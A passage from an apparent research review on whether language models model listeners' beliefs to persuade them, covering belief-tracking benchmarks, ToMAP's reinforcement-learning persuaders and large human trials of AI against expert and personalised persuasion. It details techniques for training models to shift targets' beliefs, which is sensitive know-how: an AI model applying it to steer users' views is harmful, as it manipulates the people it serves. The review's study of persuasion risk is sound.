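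This kind of agreement makes all persuaders look more effective, which weakens the claim that a win means a changed belief. It doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between o3 and people, because nobody told the targets which they were talking to. Testers could estimate the effect of this agreement by giving some targets a partner who discusses the proposals without recommending one, and by asking targets for their final choice again some days later, when they no longer have a partner to please.

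### The defence of artificial tasks

Moore and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that nobody in real life argues with a perfectly rational bot, which is that psychologists often create strange situations to find out how the mind works. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they slow down when the word "red" is in blue ink. Few people ever need to do this, but the delay shows that they read the word even when trying not to. The false-belief task is just as artificial, and its value doesn't depend on how often children have to track a moved marble.

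On this view, it doesn't matter that people seldom plan around beliefs when they persuade each other. The bot was built to test whether they can, and a more natural target would give them too many ways to win without doing so.

This justifies using an artificial task, but it doesn't show that MindGames isolates the right ability. The Stroop task works because its two conditions use the same words, colours and instructions, and differ only in whether the word matches the ink. The hidden condition of MindGames adds several demands to the revealed one, from noticing what one doesn't know to deciding when to stop asking. o3's much lower score in the hidden condition shows that it had trouble with at least one of these demands, but not which one. Replacing the bot with people changes even more at once.

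The fix is to make the game more artificial, with a series of conditions that each add one demand. The series should include pairs of games that differ only in the target's values. A persuader using either of the shortcuts described above would have no reason to change its messages until the bot's stated choice changed.

### Where the three views part

The three views disagree about what happens when a target's belief changes during a conversation. If models rely on shortcuts that usually work, they should do worst when the target comes to believe something unusual or changes its mind for an unexpected reason. If they can model the target when the task calls for it, they should track these changes too, at least when asked to. Those who distrust the tests would ask whether a model could score just as well by repeating the target's last statement.

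The two explanations also differ on whether understanding the listener makes a persuader more effective. Giving o3 a better account of what each person believes should add little to its success if it persuaded people without modelling them, but should help a lot if its main weakness is finding out what they believe.

Behaviour alone may not settle either dispute, because very different computations can produce the same message. Some researchers therefore look inside the model for a representation of the listener and check whether altering it changes what the model writes. Hu and colleagues caution that researchers who do this still have to decide which internal features would count as theory of mind.

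The remaining disagreement is about risk. A low score on a test like MindGames is reassuring only if manipulating people requires the ability the test measures and the model failed because it lacks that ability.

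## Can models follow a belief that changes during a conversation?

A persuader that doesn't notice when its target has changed their mind will keep answering an objection the target no longer has. Some researchers therefore test belief tracking separately from persuasion. The model reads a conversation between other people and answers questions about what they believed at different points. Although the model is only a spectator, these tests can show which changes in belief it follows and which it misses.

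### Planting a change at a known turn

Testers can't mark a model's answers without knowing when each belief changed. Readers of a natural conversation may disagree about this, so some testers plan the change. They write down a character's initial belief, the later belief and the turn at which it changes, then generate a dialogue that follows the plan.

In this invented example, Ben is visiting Ana on Sunday. He assumes the trains are running as usual, but Ana knows the line will be closed.

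| Turn | What happens | What Ben believes about Sunday's trains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks Ben how he is getting there | They are running |
| 2 | Ben says he will catch the 9:10 | They are running |
| 3 | Ana asks whether he will have much luggage | They are running |
| 4 | Ben says he has only a rucksack, so he can walk from the station | They are running |
| 5 | Ana says that engineers are closing the line all day | They are not running |
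| 6 | Ben says that, actually, with no trains he will have to take the bus | They are not running |

A tester could ask these questions about it:

| Question | Answer | Answerable from the last message alone? |
|---|---|---|
| What does Ben believe about the trains now? | They are not running | Yes |
| What did Ben believe before turn 5? | They were running | No |
| When did Ben's belief change? | At turn 5 | No, though "actually" suggests that it had only just changed |
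| Why did it change? | Ana told him about the closure | No |
| At turn 3, what did Ana think Ben believed? | That the trains were running | No |

A model that uses only Ben's latest statement would correctly answer the question about his current belief. It would do worse than guessing on the question about his earlier belief, because it would pick "not running" whenever that was an option. If Ben had ended by asking whether Ana's sister could give him a lift, the model would have to infer even his current belief, because his question wouldn't mention trains.

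### How DToM-Track works

In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (March 2026), Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez used this method to build a test called DToM-Track. They had Llama 3 70B play both characters in conversations about tasks such as booking a restaurant, planning a trip or seeing a doctor. Each character has a role, a goal, a personality and some private information. In one scenario, Alex wants a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings, but the manager knows it requires 24 hours' notice. Alex learns this at turn 4.

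Before each line of dialogue, the character states a thought, such as "I believe that...", which the other character can't see. The planned changes usually come between turns 4 and 8 of a ten-turn conversation. The researchers instruct the character to think the new belief at that point and to signal the change aloud, either with a phrase like "Actually" or "Wait" or by saying "I mistakenly said X, but it's actually Y". A program records each belief, the turn at which the character expressed it and whether a later one has replaced it. A language model then checks that the planned changes occurred and that each question has one clear answer.

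This produced 5,794 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Only about a fifth concern beliefs in the narrow sense, and the rest concern intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues tested six models. The table gives the scores of the best model overall, a smaller model from the same family and the average of all six.

| What the question asks for | Questions | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
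|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the state changed | 591 | 76.1% | 47.2% | 67.5% |
| The state after the change | 527 | 71.3% | 57.9% | 63.9% |
| The state at a given turn | 1,807 | 65.5% | 35.6% | 50.1% |
| What one character thinks the other believes | 768 | 62.0% | 37.0% | 47.2% |
| A character's false belief, or the truth behind it | 1,761 | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.7% |
| The state before the change | 340 | 40.9% | 12.1% | 27.7% |

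The other models were Mistral Large, Ministral 14B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 3B. All six models could usually tell what Alex believed after learning the policy and when Alex's belief had changed, but not what Alex had believed at first.

### Is the difficulty one of memory?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the models' difficulty is in keeping and retrieving earlier beliefs. They compare it to two effects in human memory: recency bias, in which recent information has too much influence, and interference, in which a new memory makes an old one harder to recall.

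Two of the scores fit this explanation well. A model that had only lost track of the earlier belief would guess and be right about 25% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 15.6%, which is too far below 25% to be chance on 340 questions. Something must have drawn these models to a wrong answer, probably the new belief. But a model with no memory failure would make the same mistakes if it ignored the word "before" and reported the latest statement.

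A memory failure is also surprising here, because the models' input includes the whole conversation, which is only ten turns long. They did much better when asked for a character's state at a given turn, which also requires looking back. But many of those states never changed, so there was no newer state to interfere. A better comparison would ask about the same replaced belief both by turn number and by its place before the update. If a model answers correctly when asked what Alex believed at turn 2, but not when asked what Alex believed before the update at turn 4, the problem is the wording of the question.

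In tests of plain recall, models show the opposite pattern. In the usual method, described in *Learning to Forget* (2026), a model reads a stream of labelled values, in which later values replace earlier ones, and then has to give the latest value for a label. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models often answer with a value that has since been replaced, and do so more often as the number of replacements grows. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), old values interfered with recall of new ones more than new values interfered with recall of old ones, in all 39 models. If following Alex's beliefs were the same kind of task, the models should have had trouble reporting the current belief, not the earlier one. But these streams can contain far more replacements than a ten-turn conversation, so the results don't directly contradict DToM-Track.

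The difference may come from what the characters say aloud. The instructions require a character to signal the new belief in speech, but not the old one. For example, Alex might only ask for a table tonight, and the reader has to infer that Alex thinks this is possible. Nguyen and colleagues' description of the prompt doesn't make clear whether the tested models saw the hidden thoughts. If they didn't, they would often have to infer the earlier belief but could read the current one in the dialogue. An explicit correction, such as "I mistakenly said X, but it's actually Y", states both beliefs. Separate scores for each kind of signal would help to distinguish these explanations, and Nguyen and colleagues plan to vary the signals in future work.

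No people took the test, so nobody knows how many questions a careful reader would get right. Language models wrote the dialogues and checked the questions, and some of the low scores may be due to faulty questions.

Nguyen and colleagues also note that the difficulty persists in larger models, but it does shrink. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the score for the earlier state rises by 25 points and the score for the current state by 16. None of the six models tested was among the leading models of early 2026, so DToM-Track gives little idea of how a current model would do.

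### What the earlier benchmarks added

Older dialogue benchmarks are more useful for this, because researchers have run newer models on some of them. FANToM, from 2023, moved false-belief questions from stories into conversations. Characters join and leave while the others keep talking, so each misses something. De Haan and colleagues explain that a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question of a given type about a story.

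*Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports that a model using a recursive reasoning method correctly answered up to 97.5% of 324 of FANToM's belief questions, scored individually. One mistake it describes is assuming that someone who joined a conversation late knows everything said before. FANToM doesn't require a model to find anything out because, as *AURA* (2026) points out, the prompt contains the full conversation.

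*NegotiationToM* (2024) used human-annotated negotiations, which made the belief changes more natural. In one example, a negotiator first believes that the other side ranks food first, firewood second and water third. In the fourth round, the negotiator realises that firewood comes first and food second. *PersuasiveToM* (2025) extended this tracking to persuasion. A model has to follow the target's desires, beliefs and intentions over several turns, and then predict or evaluate persuasion strategies, which *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) calls the application task. Nobody seems to have published results for current models on either benchmark.

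DynToM added questions about the change itself. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, planned how a character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions would develop over five linked scenes, then had GPT-4 Turbo write the scenes. Some of the 78,100 questions are about a single scene, and others are about whether something changed, why it changed, or how it developed over all five.

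Ten graduate students correctly answered 77.7% of a large sample of the questions, and GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested, scored 64.0% on the full set. GPT-4o almost matched people at saying what a character believed in a given scene (80.9% against 83.8%), but did much worse on questions about how beliefs changed (44.5% against 77.6%).

### Which changes current models follow

By October 2026, a model had scored higher overall than the students on DynToM. In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Wang and Tong (2026) ran Gemini-3.8-Flash on 1,420 of the questions, and it got 84% right. On questions about why a character's state had changed, it got only 44% right. The reported percentages fit only if 320 of the questions asked why, so Gemini must have got about 96% right on the others, which asked what a character thought and whether this had changed.

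It isn't clear how bad this is, because the wrong options in a "why" question include other events from the story, and more than one might seem a reasonable cause. Wang and Tong's own system, which has a language model build an explicit record of how a person sees each event, got 97.5% of these questions right, which suggests that the intended answers can be worked out from the text. But Wang and Tong also ran the comparison with Gemini, and researchers seldom work as hard to improve a rival system's score as they do to improve their own.

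Smaller models still do poorly on DynToM. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, which scored 13% to 36%. Guessing would score about 13%, since each question has seven or eight options. Giving Llama 3.1 8B some answered questions from the same story raised its score from 20% to 33%, so part of its difficulty was in applying abilities it already had.

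Some current models can also follow a change of mind that another character misses. In a story from *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Leo asks his mother for a red race car. While she queues, he shouts that he wants the blue robot instead, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear. The race cars have sold out, so she buys a robot and tells him that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised to find a robot in the bag. To explain his surprise, a model has to track what Leo wants, what his mother thinks he wants, and what Leo thinks she heard.

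A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 did this for 93% of the stories that can be understood from the text alone, compared with 76% for people. On stories like Leo's, it scored 57% and people scored 25%. Those figures are rough, because the models' scores correspond to 21 such stories and Claude fell to 29% when it also saw illustrations. Chen and colleagues also correct a model when it gets a question wrong, so a mistake about what the mother heard doesn't have to affect the next answer.

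Models may also report changes that didn't happen, and tests that always contain a change can miss this weakness. *MuSeToM* (2026) includes cases with no change. On its stories from BigToM, an older benchmark, GPT-4o recognised 89% of the real changes. In one of the two groups of stories without a change, it was right only 54% of the time, while Qwen3-235B, a newer open model, was right 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues removed items without a detectable change from DToM-Track, so a model could do well there even if it reported a change every time. A persuader with this weakness might stop arguing before the target's belief had changed.

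Current models may also register a change in someone's beliefs without accounting for its later effects. Wang and Tong wrote two sequences of events that differ in one early detail. That detail should lead the person in each sequence to interpret the same later events in opposite ways. Gemini-3.8-Flash kept distinguishing between the two versions of the person, though less sharply than human annotators did. GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gradually came to describe both versions as reacting in the same direction. This looks like an important failure because someone who has been misled once may interpret every later reassurance differently. But Wang and Tong describe only one pair of sequences, so the result needs to be replicated.

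In a long conversation, a system may also have to choose which turns to show the model. *TrackMem* (2026) compares two ways of choosing about 27 turns from financial dialogues. On questions about revised views, choosing turns that resembled the question scored 70.2, while using a structured record of the conversation scored 86.5. Overall, the two methods found nearly the same share of the relevant turns, so the record probably did more than supply missing evidence. The record did slightly worse on questions about a person's stance, where the evidence is often in turns that don't name what the stance is about.

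A high score on these tests doesn't necessarily reflect much understanding of how beliefs change. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory system that weighs new evidence against old. On 385 questions from LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, keeping only the latest statement worked about as well. LoCoMo seldom includes contradictory or unreliable statements, where weighing the evidence should help, such as when a target says "fair enough" just to end an argument.

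Real people's changes of belief could be more realistic than the planned ones. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) had people rate how strongly they believed a claim after every turn of a persuasive conversation. A tester could give a model the same conversations and ask it to estimate each rating. Nobody would have told these people to say when they changed their minds, so the model would have to notice gradual and unspoken changes.

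### When the other person conceals something

A transcript may not contain what the model needs to know, particularly if one party is hiding it. *AIDG* (2026) describes a game in which one model tries to work out a secret that another is trying to hide. The results partly reflect how well models follow rules. When models had to defend a secret while answering only "yes", "no" or "maybe", some were disqualified up to 72% of the time.

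*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) compares people and models in group role-plays where each participant has private information. The largest gap between people and models was in asking others for the right information, where people scored 0.78 and the best model, GPT-5 with a coaching prompt, scored 0.32. Only five scenarios had human players, with three people in each, but the result resembles o3's difficulty in the hidden condition of Moore and colleagues' games.

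### Choosing remarks that change minds

*Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, January 2026) introduced SocialMindChange, which tests whether a model can steer mental states as well as track them. It follows DynToM's design of five linked scenes, but with four characters, typically someone who needs support, a guide, a competitive peer and a supportive peer. The model plays the guide and has to move the others' mental states towards a goal, such as making the person who needs support more hopeful while keeping the group together.

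All 96,000 questions are multiple-choice, so the model doesn't write any dialogue. In some, it picks the guide's next remark, such as one that keeps the target from withdrawing but doesn't drive away the competitive peer. In others, it predicts how the remark will change several characters' states by the next scene, identifies why it will have that effect, or chooses a plan for all five scenes that would reach the goal. The model's choice doesn't affect what happens next, so it never has to respond to the results of a bad remark.

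Liang and Nakamura tested nine models, and five graduate students answered a fifth of the questions. Each range in this table covers questions about beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions.

| | Picking a remark | Predicting, explaining or planning changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73–86% | 75–79% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62–77% | 33–41% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46–74% | 33–35% | 36.9% |

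The nine models averaged 22.4%, but this average is a poor measure of what models can do. DeepSeek-V2 scored 4.2%, about the same as guessing among 24 options, so it may often have failed to answer in the required form. GPT-4o is from 2024, and the scores on DynToM and CoMMET suggest that a current model would do much better.

GPT-4o was nearly as good as people at picking a remark, and slightly better when the aim was to change what someone did, but about half as good at answering questions about how remarks change people. A model can often find a supportive remark by following general rules, such as reassuring people and avoiding blame, without working out how each person in the group will take it.

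Liang and Nakamura also found better evidence of interference than DToM-Track provides. They extended some of the stories to seven scenes and asked about the change from each scene to the next. GPT-4o was right 46% of the time about the change from the first scene to the second, but only 21% of the time about the change from the third to the fourth. When they deleted everything after the fourth scene, accuracy on the latter question rose to 35%, so the deleted scenes must have been making it harder to answer. This may have been because they contained newer mental states or just because they made the text longer. Repeating the test with unrelated text in the later scenes would show which. In the standard five-scene stories, deleting the last scene raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

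Adding people made the task harder too. GPT-4o's score fell from 48.9% with four characters to 45.3% with five and 37.5% with six.

### Does good tracking predict good steering?

SocialMindChange partly answers this question. Liang and Nakamura checked whether GPT-4o understood the situation when it predicted the effect of a remark. For each prediction, they looked at GPT-4o's answers to related questions about the characters' current states, the social meaning of the remark and what the characters believed about each other.

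| | Predicted the effect correctly | Predicted it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the situation | 9–10% | 8–12% |
| Misunderstood some of it | 14–22% | 60–68% |

GPT-4o predicted the effect correctly about half the time when it understood the situation, and at most about a quarter of the time when it didn't. This may be because some scenes were easier both to understand and to make predictions about. Still, most of its correct predictions came in cases where it had misunderstood something, which Liang and Nakamura attribute partly to shallow patterns in the questions.

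Predicting the effect of a remark and choosing a remark are different tasks. Saxena and colleagues found a large gap between knowing a mental state and using it. They tested models on SimpleToM, a set of short stories with separate questions about what a character knows and what the character will do. Llama 3.1 8B identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Adding a reminder of the mental state to the prompt raised the accuracy of its behaviour predictions to 63.2%.

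Comparisons between models also give little reason to treat tracking scores as a measure of steering. Some of the best predictors in Riemer and colleagues' games played badly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than GPT-5 at answering Slater and colleagues' questions about false beliefs but not at creating false beliefs. A very poor tracking score is evidence against a model steering people by modelling them, since a plan based on a wrong picture of someone's beliefs will usually fail. A high score shows only that the model could have had an accurate picture to plan from.

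None of these studies measured both tracking and steering in the same persuasive conversation. A tester could do this in MindGames by pausing after each of the bot's replies and asking a copy of the persuader what the bot now knows and values, which wouldn't affect the game. If models won mainly when the copy was right, tracking would matter for steering. If they lost just as often when the copy was right as when it was wrong, their difficulty would be in using what they had tracked.

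## Does a model of the listener make a persuader more effective?

If persuaders succeed by understanding the target, a persuader with a better account of the target's beliefs should change more minds. Some researchers have tested this by building such an account into a language model and having it argue with other models. Others have given models personal information about human targets, or removed a model's other advantages, such as speed. The extra knowledge usually helped with simulated targets. With people, it has mattered much less than the number of facts the persuader offers, but in most of these studies, all the persuaders being compared could respond to what the target said.

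### How ToMAP works

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small language models to persuade other models and gave the persuaders two sources of information about the target. The persuader and the target each speak three times about a controversial claim, such as that a $15 minimum wage will increase unemployment. The target's instructions make it disagree at the start.

The persuader has two sources of information. The counterclaim predictor is a prompt that makes the persuader model list reasons someone might believe the opposite of its claim. The attitude predictor estimates how strongly the target currently agrees with three of these reasons. In an example about the US vice presidency, it rates the target as fully agreeing (8/8) that the vice president supports the president's work, but undecided (4/8) about the importance of the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate.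 The persuader can then concentrate on the vote.

Prompting a language model for these estimates didn't work well. GPT-4o picked the right one of five ratings 40% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 3B, one of the models that Han and colleagues trained as persuaders, did so 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. Han and colleagues instead used a text encoder, which turns the conversation and the counterclaim into lists of numbers, and trained a small classifier to predict the rating from those numbers. The classifier was right 60% of the time, but it had learned from about 25,000 examples of one target's ratings, so this doesn't show that it would predict the ratings of targets in general better than GPT-4o does.

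To measure persuasion, Han and colleagues ask the target to rate its agreement with the claim Q from 0 to 4, then do the same for the opposite claim. They combine the two ratings because language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite:

S = 0.5 + [*s*(Q) − *s*(not Q)] / 8

Suppose the target starts by partly disagreeing that the minimum wage will increase unemployment (1) and partly agreeing that it won't (3). Its agreement score is 0.5 + (1 − 3)/8 = 0.25. By the end, it is neutral about the first claim (2) and partly disagrees with the second (1), so its score is 0.5 + (2 − 1)/8 = 0.625. The persuader has raised the score by 0.375, or 37.5 points. A target that fully agreed with both claims would score 0.5, the same as a neutral one.

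The persuader learns by reinforcement learning. The reward for each message depends on how much the score changes by the end of the target's reply. A gain is divided by the largest gain still possible, so a rise from 0.25 to 0.625 gives a reward of 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. Because each message is rewarded separately, the persuader gets no credit for asking a question whose answer only becomes useful two messages later. ToMAP therefore teaches the model to use a supplied estimate of what the target thinks, rather than to find this out itself.

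### What the modules added

Averaged over three targets and three collections of claims, the Qwen persuader shifted targets by 17.5 points with the two modules and 14.6 points with the same training but no modules. For a persuader based on Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 24.4 and 21.8. GPT-4o, which had no special training in persuasion, shifted targets by 12.5 points. Han and colleagues report that the modules gave a relative gain of 26%, but the gain calculated from these averages is about 20% for Qwen and 12% for Llama.

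The averages hide large differences between targets:

| Persuader | Target | Before training | Training alone | Training with modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen 3B | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3B | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

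Both persuaders trained only with Qwen 2.5 7B as the target, and the modules added 4 to 5 points with this target. With the Llama target, the modules lowered the Qwen persuader's score. With Phi-4, training alone had lowered its score, and the apparently large gain from the modules did little more than bring it back to where it started. In a further test of the Qwen persuader, the modules added about 4 points with Qwen3-Next 80B, a larger model from the same family as the training target, and nothing with GPT-4o-mini.

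The attitude predictor was also trained only on conversations with Qwen 2.5 7B, which may explain much of this pattern. If its estimates are wrong for Llama, a persuader that relies on them will address the wrong objections. The drop with Llama is therefore compatible with the view that modelling the target matters, but it suggests that ToMAP learned more about one listener than about how to model a new one. Measuring the predictor's accuracy separately for each target would help check this.

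Han and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Showing the estimates to an untrained model had little effect. The untrained Qwen persuader scored 8.2 with them and 8.4 without. GPT-4o's score rose from 10.2 to 11.7 with the estimates, but it rose to 12.1 when the researchers told it to think for longer. The trained persuader's score fell from 19.2 to 14.5 without the estimates, so it did use them. The small effect on untrained models fits Riemer and colleagues' finding that a model can predict a partner well without adapting to the prediction.

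The gain seems to have come from the estimates of the target's attitudes. A persuader trained with the list of counterclaims but no estimates scored 11.9, while one trained with neither scored 14.7. The persuader without modules repeated itself more as training went on. The counterclaims prevented this, but the extra variety didn't make the persuader more persuasive without the estimates, which suggests that the modules did more than give it more to talk about.

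It is less clear how accurate the estimates need to be. When Han and colleagues replaced them with the target's true ratings, the persuader scored 19.4, almost the same as with estimates that were wrong about 40% of the time. They conclude that the predictor is reliable, and many of its errors may be near misses. But the persuader may also have responded more to the presence of ratings than to their values. The researchers could test this by giving it ratings from a different conversation, as *EpiAgent* did when it replaced inferred beliefs with random ones. If the persuader still scored about 19, it couldn't be relying on what this particular target thought.

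Longer conversations are better evidence that the modules help a persuader adapt. When each side spoke ten times instead of three, the persuader without modules stopped making progress and lost some of its earlier gains. The persuader with modules kept improving, and by the tenth turn its shift was 10.6 points larger.

*Think Thrice Before You Speak* describes another way for a persuader to model its target. The persuader draws on examples of earlier persuasion to infer the target's desires, then the target's beliefs, then a suitable strategy. With this method, the small model Qwen3-8B outperformed GPT-5 by 1.2% at predicting desires, 22.8% at predicting beliefs and 17.0% at predicting strategies. These scores measure agreement with annotations of existing dialogues, so a persuader could get better at choosing the original speaker's strategy without getting better at changing minds.

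### Is a shift in a model's rating real persuasion?

All of ToMAP's targets were language models. To check the targets' ratings of their own attitudes, Han and colleagues had people read 100 conversations and judge the target's final attitude on the same five-point scale. Their judgements matched the target's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the ratings fit what the targets had said, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded a person.

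There is reason to doubt that moving a simulated target's belief shows a persuader is effective. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* tests a deliberately bad persuader that only repeats that the proposition is true or that it is false. On average, this persuader moved ordinary simulated targets more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the target's belief almost unchanged at 0.03, while the repeated sentence moved it to 0.92.

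The researchers then ranked this persuader against five leading models. It came first with one kind of simulated target and second with another, but last with a target that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates them by a fixed rule. A persuader trained with ordinary simulated targets may therefore learn to exploit weaknesses that people don't have. ToMAP's comparison is still fair in one respect, because the persuaders with and without modules faced the same targets. But nobody seems to have tested whether ToMAP's modules help persuade people.

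### AI against expert persuaders

Most researchers who study this with people start with AI persuaders that already work and try to find where their advantage comes from. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. In three of them, each target rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell targets whether their partner was a person or an AI.

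The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders, including the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000. After they had lost to the AI, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

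| Human persuaders | Their effect on targets (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Coaching increased the debaters' effect by about one point, which could be chance. When the researchers contacted the targets again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

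The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This is strong evidence that the AI didn't win by understanding its targets better than the debaters did. If it had, it should still have chosen better words when it was slowed down and had 55 words per message. The AI may still have had a model of its targets, since it did as well as some of the best debaters in the world. Both may have understood the targets equally well, or both may have relied on arguments that work on most people.

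Hackenburg and colleagues think the fast AI did better because it fitted more facts into each conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slow version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Averages over large groups usually correlate more strongly than individual conversations do, so counting the claims in a single conversation would predict its outcome much less well. But once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

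Human persuaders who tried to tailor their approach were not measurably more persuasive than those who relied on facts. Persuaders reported doing this in 71% of the human conversations, saying they had relied more on stories, the target's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. They chose their own approach, so those who listened may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

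Besides affecting the number of facts, slowing the AI down lowered targets' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their ratings of how well they felt understood by about 7. A persuader with 55 words has less room both for new facts and for dealing with what the target has just said.

In the fourth experiment, targets could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for several years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased average donations by about 7p and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21p. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. This experiment had no slow version of the AI, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from speed. Choosing how much of a £1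 bonus to donate is also a low-stakes decision. About four and a half months later, the effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

### How much does personal information add?

A more direct test is to tell some persuaders about the target and see whether they persuade better than those who aren't told. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities did this in three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025).

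They personalised the conversations in three ways. One was to put the target's initial rating and written explanation of it into the model's prompt. Another was to train models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. The last was to use the same details to train a reward model, which here is a second model that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be. None of these methods added more than one point. The table compares their average effect with those of other changes:

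| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But models were less persuasive when researchers told them to draw out the target's views before arguing than when they were given a basic prompt. A persuader has to draw out the target's views in a similar way in the hidden condition of MindGames. Human targets volunteer their reasons anyway, so the questions may have taken up time that the model could have used to make its case.

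The result with the reward model fits the information account less well. Before each message, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one based on the conversation so far. Choosing replies this way added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, those would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing different prompts, but most of the gain probably came from something other than the number of claims. The chosen replies may have suited the conversation better, or they may have been the kind that would persuade anyone. The gain was much smaller, about 0.6 points, for models that companies had already trained extensively.

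Smaller trials of personalisation disagree with one another. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each had a short online debate with another person or GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of increasing agreement than a human opponent without it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information either, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

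The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it (p = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) puts the advantage at 49%, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128% (p = 0.07), so the trial is compatible with a large benefit from personalisation or with none. GPT-4 also had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one.

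Studies of single messages are just as mixed. In Matz, Teeny and colleagues' *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts' *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found no advantage for political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to demographic details. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they accept that this doesn't prove personalisation is ineffective, and that later models may do better. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalised debater did worse than a plain one, but a system that combined personalisation with statistics did best.

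In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people charity appeals written for someone of their own age, gender, politics and religiosity, appeals written for someone quite different, and generic appeals. The mismatched appeals were a particularly useful control because they were tailored just as much as the matched ones, so comparing the two shows whether the fit matters. People gave less in response to mismatched appeals in the first experiment and more in response to matched ones in the second. Neither effect appeared in both experiments, so the evidence that the fit matters is suggestive but weak.

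### Relevant facts and tailored facts

The results may conflict partly because "personalisation" covers several different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes between signalling that a message is for a particular person, giving people information about themselves, and choosing content that addresses what determines their behaviour. Only the last depends much on a model of what the person believes.

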